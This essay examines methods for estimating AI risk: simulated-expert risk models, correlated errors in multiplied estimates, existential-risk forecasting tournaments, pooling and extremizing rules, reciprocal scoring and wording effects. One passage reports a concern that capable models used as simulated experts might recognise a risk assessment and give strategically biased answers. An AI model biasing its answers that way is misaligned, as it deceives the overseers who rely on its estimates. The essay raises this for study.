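The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply, so if two quantities are each estimated 70% lower, the estimate of total damage is about one-eleventh of the human one. The human estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

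The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, since five personas of one model share most of its errors. The human experts' uncertainty about total damage had a longer tail for more capable hypothetical AI systems, which seems sensible for systems nobody has seen. The simulated experts' uncertainty had no clear pattern. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable system, though the prompt specified that it could do everything the weaker one could.

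None of this shows which group was more accurate. Murray and colleagues also compared simulated experts with the two groups in the pilot. The simulated estimates were close to those of one group, and Murray and colleagues describe them as resembling the more conservative humans. If the human panel had contained only people who thought like group B, the simulated experts might have seemed to match human judgment almost perfectly.

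The researchers also checked whether the human experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges much more sensibly than others. This correlation doesn't test calibration, because it depends only on the order of the widths. An expert who made every range ten times narrower would get the same result.

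### How multiplication brings overconfidence back

Even if every expert's range for each step is perfectly calibrated, the range for the total can be far too narrow. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a best-guess probability of success of 25% and a 90% range of 12.5% to 50%. Multiplying the best guesses gives about 0.1% for the whole attack.

Taking logarithms turns the product of the five steps into a sum, and the standard deviation of that sum measures the uncertainty. Suppose each step's logarithm has standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, their variances add and the total has standard deviation √5 σ, or about 2.24σ. If the errors are fully shared, so that an analyst who is too low on one step is too low by the same factor on all of them, the standard deviations add and the total is 5σ. Assuming independence when the errors are fully shared therefore understates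 the standard deviation by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

In general, if any two steps' errors have correlation ρ, the total standard deviation is σ√(5 + 20ρ). The last column assumes that the logarithms are normal:

| Correlation between steps' errors | Correct 90% range for the total | How often the range that assumes independence contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 times either way | 90% |
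| 0.2 | 8 times either way | 78% |
| 0.5 | 15 times either way | 66% |
| 1 | 32 times either way | 54% |

Assuming independence also understates the expected damage, by a factor of roughly six when errors are fully shared, because the cases where every step is easier than expected raise the average.

This problem is different from the dependence between steps of an attack, which the cyber models do handle. Attackers who have broken into a network are more likely to succeed at the next step than attackers in general, so the researchers ask for each step's probability given success at the one before. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is valid if they are right, but conditioning doesn't help if experts misjudge all of them in the same direction.

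Drawing every number in a run from the same expert captures part of the shared error, because a generally pessimistic expert stays pessimistic throughout the run. But the simulation still draws each of that expert's numbers separately. If an expert is unsure whether success on hacking puzzles carries over to real attacks, that doubt affects every step, and separate draws largely average it out. If all nine experts make the same mistake, no way of sampling them will reveal it.

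*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. But estimating the correlations takes a lot of work, since five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45.

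Asking experts about the shared cause directly takes less work. The analyst could ask how likely it is that benchmark results carry over to real attacks, then ask for every step's probability twice, once assuming they do and once assuming they don't. If that isn't possible, the analyst can at least run the simulation with independent errors and again with fully shared ones to see how much the result depends on whether errors are shared.

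### Models that estimate the risks of models

The workshop report, three of whose authors also worked on the December cyber models, raises a further problem with simulated experts. They are built on the same kind of system whose risks they estimate. If a language model is wrong about what language models can do, the error will affect every estimate it gives. Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable models may recognise when they are being used in a risk assessment and give strategically biased answers.

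There is no evidence that this happened in the cyber models. Still, if the simulated experts erred, they did so in the dangerous direction, towards lower risk. Jackson and colleagues don't want to rule out simulated experts, because human experts are scarce and expensive. They call for more validation and for combining simulated estimates with human oversight. In the December study, one human expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values. A reviewer can catch a strange number this way, but would probably miss a modest bias across hundreds of plausible estimates.

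The report also argues for building several risk models of the same harm instead of one. A model designed to show whether a risk has crossed a limit may be a poor guide to which defense works best. If models with different structures give similar results, the conclusion depends less on any one set of assumptions, and where the results differ, analysts learn which assumptions matter. Two models might differ tenfold on annual damage and still rank defenses in the same order, which is enough for choosing between those defenses.

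As with panels of judges, agreement between models is weaker evidence if they rely on the same benchmarks and simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging weights each model by how accurate its past predictions were. Weather forecasters can check their models every day, but a risk analyst with no outcomes to check against has to start from something like equal weights.

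Researchers may eventually be able to check some cybercrime estimates against real outcomes. Murray and colleagues predict a substantial rise in ransomware attacks that both encrypt and steal data once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect security firms to be able to observe the rise. If it doesn't happen, that would be evidence against their model, although better defenses could also explain its absence. They also plan to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers, which would be a cleaner test because the experimenters control who gets the AI system.

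## Estimating catastrophic risk without outcomes to check against

Analysts may one day compare their ransomware estimates with real attacks, but no one can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and would leave no one to score them. Without outcomes, an evaluator who pools these forecasts can't fit a recalibration curve or measure how many errors the forecasters share.

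Observing no catastrophes gives little information about how small the risk is. Suppose an event happened in none of 300 independent cases. If its true rate were 1%, we would see this record about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the rate is probably below 1%. But the record barely distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.001%. For extinction caused by AI, there is only one case, and it hasn't resolved. If one forecaster gives a 0.4% chance by 2100 and another gives 3%, humanity's survival until then would shift the odds toward the first forecaster by a factor of only 0.996/0.97, or about 1.03.

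### A tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them.

Paying for accuracy doesn't work when a question resolves in 2100. For questions beyond 2030, the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, explains that most of the money went to things other than predicting extinction, such as persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller events like a limited nuclear exchange.

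These were the median forecasts for 2100, with the first two rows from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The last row compares superforecasters with the AI experts, and it counts a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

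Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, as did a fifth of the superforecasters. People who stay for months to debate catastrophic risks may well take them more seriously than those who leave.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if the participants weighed evidence as Bayesians. It makes more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where no result would soon show them to be wrong.

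### What the first resolved questions revealed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk ...* reports on a tournament in which 38 of 172 questions had known answers by 2025. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Individuals did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The medians probably beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

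On AI progress, even the groups' pooled forecasts were far too low. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
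| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Counted as one outcome, they are only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

The experts may also just expect fast change in their own fields. Climate experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

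No ordinary pooling rule could have corrected the forecasts for the mathematics olympiad. The mean of the 2.3% and 8.6% forecasts is 5.5%, and their log-odds pool is 4.5%. Extremizing the log-odds pool away from one half by a factor of 2 would have lowered it to 0.2%. Averaging reduces only the errors that judges don't share. The medians gained a standard deviation in accuracy because individual errors cancelled, but the probabilities for AI progress stayed too low because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction.

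The pattern has continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they had overestimated it only slightly.

Faster progress probably raises the risk of extinction, but it doesn't show how much to raise the estimates. Extinction also depends on whether very capable AI would act against people and whether it could kill nearly all of them, and benchmark scores don't measure either. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risk.

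That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 people, that is only about two standard errors from zero. The tournament gives no reason to trust either camp more, but it doesn't show that skill is unrelated to risk estimates.

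### Newer panels of experts and models

The institute has since set up a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Every month, 339 experts from industry, academia and policy answer new questions. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The last row assumes no scenario and comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

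| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | – |

A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75% should put the risk by 2050 at 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5%, or 2%. The same weights give 0.31% by 2030. Both figures match the last row. The match is partly luck, since the medians come from different people and the calculation leaves out any scenario between rapid and slow progress. Still, it suggests that the panel's answers are roughly consistent with one another. An evaluator can check consistency without outcomes, though consistent answers can all be wrong.

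The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasts like these may resolve within a few years, but getting them right would be weak evidence that someone can accurately forecast an event that kills billions.

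The choice of panel can matter far more than the choice of pooling rule. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and researchers attending a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Disempowerment is a broader outcome than extinction, but this difference probably explains only part of the gap from the tournament's 3% and 0.38%.

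Language models now also make such forecasts. The dashboard in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) combines weekly forecasts from several frontier models. Each model does its own research before giving a probability, and estimates how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Fatigue doesn't limit how many questions a model can answer, so researchers can ask about many dates and levels of severity.

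Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success on traditional questions declines on other kinds. Questions about extinction are very different from traditional ones. The models have also read many of the same published estimates of AI risk, so their agreement with human experts, or with one another, may only show that they are repeating those estimates.

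### Two medians and many possible answers

Suppose an evaluator wants to combine the tournament's two medians for extinction caused by AI, 0.38% and 3%, into one number. Their mean is 1.7%. Pooling the log-odds gives 1.1%, because the odds are 0.0038 and 0.0309 and their geometric mean is 0.0109.

These two answers are close. But if the evaluator extremizes the log-odds pool, as studies of other forecasts recommend, the result depends heavily on the reference point. With a factor of 2, 1.1% becomes 0.012% if the reference point is one half, and 54% if it is a base rate of 0.01%.

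| Reference point | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 9.4% | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.012% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.33% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 1.1% | 10% | 54% |

In the formula, 1.1% is evidence against extinction if the starting point is 50%, and strong evidence for it if the starting point is 0.01%. Doubling the evidence therefore lowers the estimate in the first case and raises it in the second.

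No historical record provides the right prior probability for extinction by AI. Humanity has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, which suggests that natural hazards cause extinction at a rate below about 0.1% per century. That rate is little guide to the risk from advanced AI, which didn't exist in any of those centuries. A prior of one half is no better supported, because having two possible outcomes doesn't make them equally likely.

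The factor is equally uncertain. The best factors in Satopää and colleagues' 2014 study of geopolitical forecasts ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. Applying them to 1.1%, with one half as the reference point, gives estimates from 0.5% down to 0.000002%.

Extremizing may also be unnecessary. It makes sense when judges hold different evidence and haven't shared it, but the tournament's participants had months to exchange arguments, and their question materials listed earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them 5%. Much of their evidence was therefore shared. If the base rate lies between the two groups' medians, one group found reasons to go below it and the other to go above it, and tempering is often better in that situation.

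Without evidence for a particular factor and reference point, the evaluator should leave the pooled estimate unadjusted. Weighting the groups differently is much less risky. Even giving the AI experts all the weight would raise the mean only from 1.7% to 3%.

### Mean or log-odds for very small probabilities

The choice between the mean and the log-odds pool matters more when forecasts are further apart. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives 0.1%. The mean is 5.05% and the log-odds pool is 1.04%. If the second expert lowers the estimate to 0.01%, the mean falls only to 5.005%, but the log-odds pool falls to 0.33%.

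Supporters of the log-odds pool think the combined estimate should fall. The second expert may be an insider with good evidence that the catastrophe is nearly impossible, while the first may be saying 10% only because they have no information. In that case, the less informed expert's answer largely determines the mean. Supporters can also point to the log-odds pool's better scores on resolved questions.

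However, that record doesn't include the extreme probabilities in dispute. In one of the Metaculus comparisons, which covered 847 questions, every forecast was between 1% and 99%, so it couldn't show what happens when one judge says 0.01%, or how often judges who give such low probabilities are right.

The case for the mean is the same as with the two interpretations of a marking scheme: one of several models of the world may be right, and nobody knows which. A log-odds pool of possible worlds also depends on how someone happens to describe them. In each row below, the overall chance of disaster is 10%:

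| Possible worlds | Mean | Log-odds pool, same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Half have a 9.9% risk and half 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Half have a 19% risk and half 1% | 10% | 4.6% |
| A tenth have a 99.1% risk and the rest 0.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

All three rows can describe the same draw from the same set of urns, depending on how much of the process we treat as settled. A sensible estimate of the risk shouldn't change with the description, so the log-odds pool is the wrong method here.

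Expected loss leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would prevent a $500 million loss. If the 10% expert is right, the safeguard saves $50 million on average, and if the 0.1% expert is right, it saves $0.5 million. If the two experts are equally likely to be right, the expected saving is $25.25 million, which is 5.05% of $500 million. The log-odds pool implies a saving of about $5.2 million, which is less than the safeguard's cost, so relying on it would mean rejecting the safeguard.

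Supporters of the log-odds pool answer that each expert has already weighed several models, so their forecasts shouldn't be treated as separate possible worlds. The experts disagree because they hold different evidence. On this view, the best estimate doesn't depend on how it will be used, and a large possible loss is no reason to raise it. I think this is right about experts who really have weighed the alternatives. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether they have, and for AI risk we often don't know. A forecaster who says 0.01% may have weighed the alternatives, or may simply assume that AI will never be powerful enough to matter.

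An evaluator who can't tell which case applies should average over the two models of the panel. For the forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, the mean is 5.05% and the log-odds pool is 1.04%, so weighting the two models equally gives 3.0%. Even a modest chance that the mean is the right rule keeps the estimate well above the log-odds pool.

As with the steps of a cyberattack, averaging too early in the calculation can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 10% per year. Averaging these rates gives 5.05% per year, which implies a 0.6% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century. But that chance is 90% if the first expert is right and almost zero if the second is. The estimate should be the average of those two chances, 45%.

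An essay entered for a prize on AI risk shows how much the log-odds pool and the mean can differ. It broke an AI catastrophe into a chain of conditions, collected people's probabilities for each, and used them to simulate many possible worlds. The risk was below 1% in a third of these worlds and above 35% in 7.6% of them. The essay's headline estimate, the log-odds pool, was 1.6%, while the mean was about 9.7%.

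The essay treats the spread as more important than either summary, and defends the lower figure as the result of a reasonable way to combine forecasts. But if the simulated worlds are possibilities and ours is one of them, the chance of catastrophe is 9.7%, for the same reason as with the urns. The log-odds pool could still be useful earlier in the calculation, to combine different people's estimates of a single condition.

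### Near-term questions

Since nobody can score forecasts of catastrophic risk against outcomes, researchers look for earlier events that would change those forecasts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to generate 75 questions about such events.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 25% chance of appearing by 2030, and that it would raise her estimate to 9%. Her estimate if it doesn't appear must then be 1%, because 0.25 × 9% + 0.75 × 1% = 3%. By 2030 she will either triple her estimate or cut it to a third. Whether the sign will appear is therefore a useful question, but nobody can check her judgment of what it means for the risk.

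Near-term questions can settle a dispute only if the two sides answer them differently. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. If one side gives an event a 40% chance, the other gives it 30%, and the event happens, the odds favoring the first side over the second rise by a factor of 1.33. Raising those odds tenfold would take eight such events, all independent and all favoring the same side.

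A more focused project asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. This gap is so wide that even the answer to a very good question would leave most of it in place.

Near-term questions are better at exposing shared errors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists predicted the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported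 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. The three groups' forecasts were close together, and all were probably too low.

### Predicting what others will forecast

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters feedback in days instead of decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes randomly dividing accurate forecasters into separate teams and having each team predict the other's median forecast. If the teams can't collude and expect each other to work hard on the question, each team's best prediction is usually its own best estimate of the truth. The paper reports that scores on this task correlate highly with ordinary accuracy, at least on short-run questions, but recommends treating these scores warily.

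The method can't detect an error that both teams share. If everyone underestimates AI progress, the team that best predicts the others' underestimate wins. A forecaster who knows something the others don't has a reason to withhold it and predict what the others will say.

In the tournament, people with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' views, gave lower estimates of every risk. Superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38% overall but 0.088% among the fifth with the best scores. Weighting people by these scores would therefore cut the estimate to about a quarter.

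The superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores are weak evidence that the lower figure is right. They outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which would lower their reciprocal scores whether or not their worries were justified.

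### Changing the wording

An evaluator can test how much an estimate depends on the question's wording by randomly assigning panel members different versions. The institute did this with members of the public. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events.

The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000. Pooling them would be pointless because the result depends so heavily on the method. Averaging the probabilities gives 2.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.006%. The test shows that most of these people had no stable estimate to report. It doesn't show which version is closer to the truth, or how much of the difference came from the examples rather than the odds.

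An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom had already thought about the topic, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a critic pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller than 750,000 would still matter. Evaluators should run the same test on their own panels, because it takes almost no resources and doesn't require known outcomes.

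Wording can also mislead the people who report the results. The institute first reported that its average expert gave a rapid-progress scenario a 23% chance by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* now explains that the experts had predicted 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that reality was closest to that scenario. The institute corrected its report after readers noticed the mistake.

The probability an expert gives a scenario can differ a lot from the vote share she expects it to get. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 30% chance. If it happens, she expects 70% of the panel to choose that scenario, and if it doesn't, 3%. Her expected vote share is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 3%, or about 23%. Another expert could reach the same share with a different probability, so an evaluator can't work out the probability from the vote share alone. An evaluator who used the 23% to weight the slow and rapid scenarios would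 give rapid progress less weight than the expert does.

### Reporting the spread

When there are no outcomes to check against, a single pooled number leaves out most of what an evaluator knows about a panel. Suppose nine forecasters put a risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 2.1%. If the decision depends on expected loss, the one high forecast accounts for nearly all of it, and anyone who sees only the median won't know that forecast exists. The 1.7% calculated from the tournament has the same limitation, since it is the mean of two medians and not of 169 people's forecasts.

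A confidence interval around the median doesn't solve this. For the tournament's estimates of extinction from any cause, the upper ends of the 95% intervals were only about two to five times the lower ends. These intervals estimate how much the median would change with another sample of similar people, so they would be just as narrow if all of those people shared the same mistake.

A report is more useful if it gives each group's median and quartiles, the exact wording of the question, and both the mean and the log-odds pool without extremizing. Readers can then see which decisions depend on the method. For example, if a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk of extinction by AI is above 0.1%, both of the tournament's medians are high enough to justify it. If the threshold is 1.5%, the experts' median and the mean are high enough, but the superforecasters' median and the log-odds pool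 aren't.
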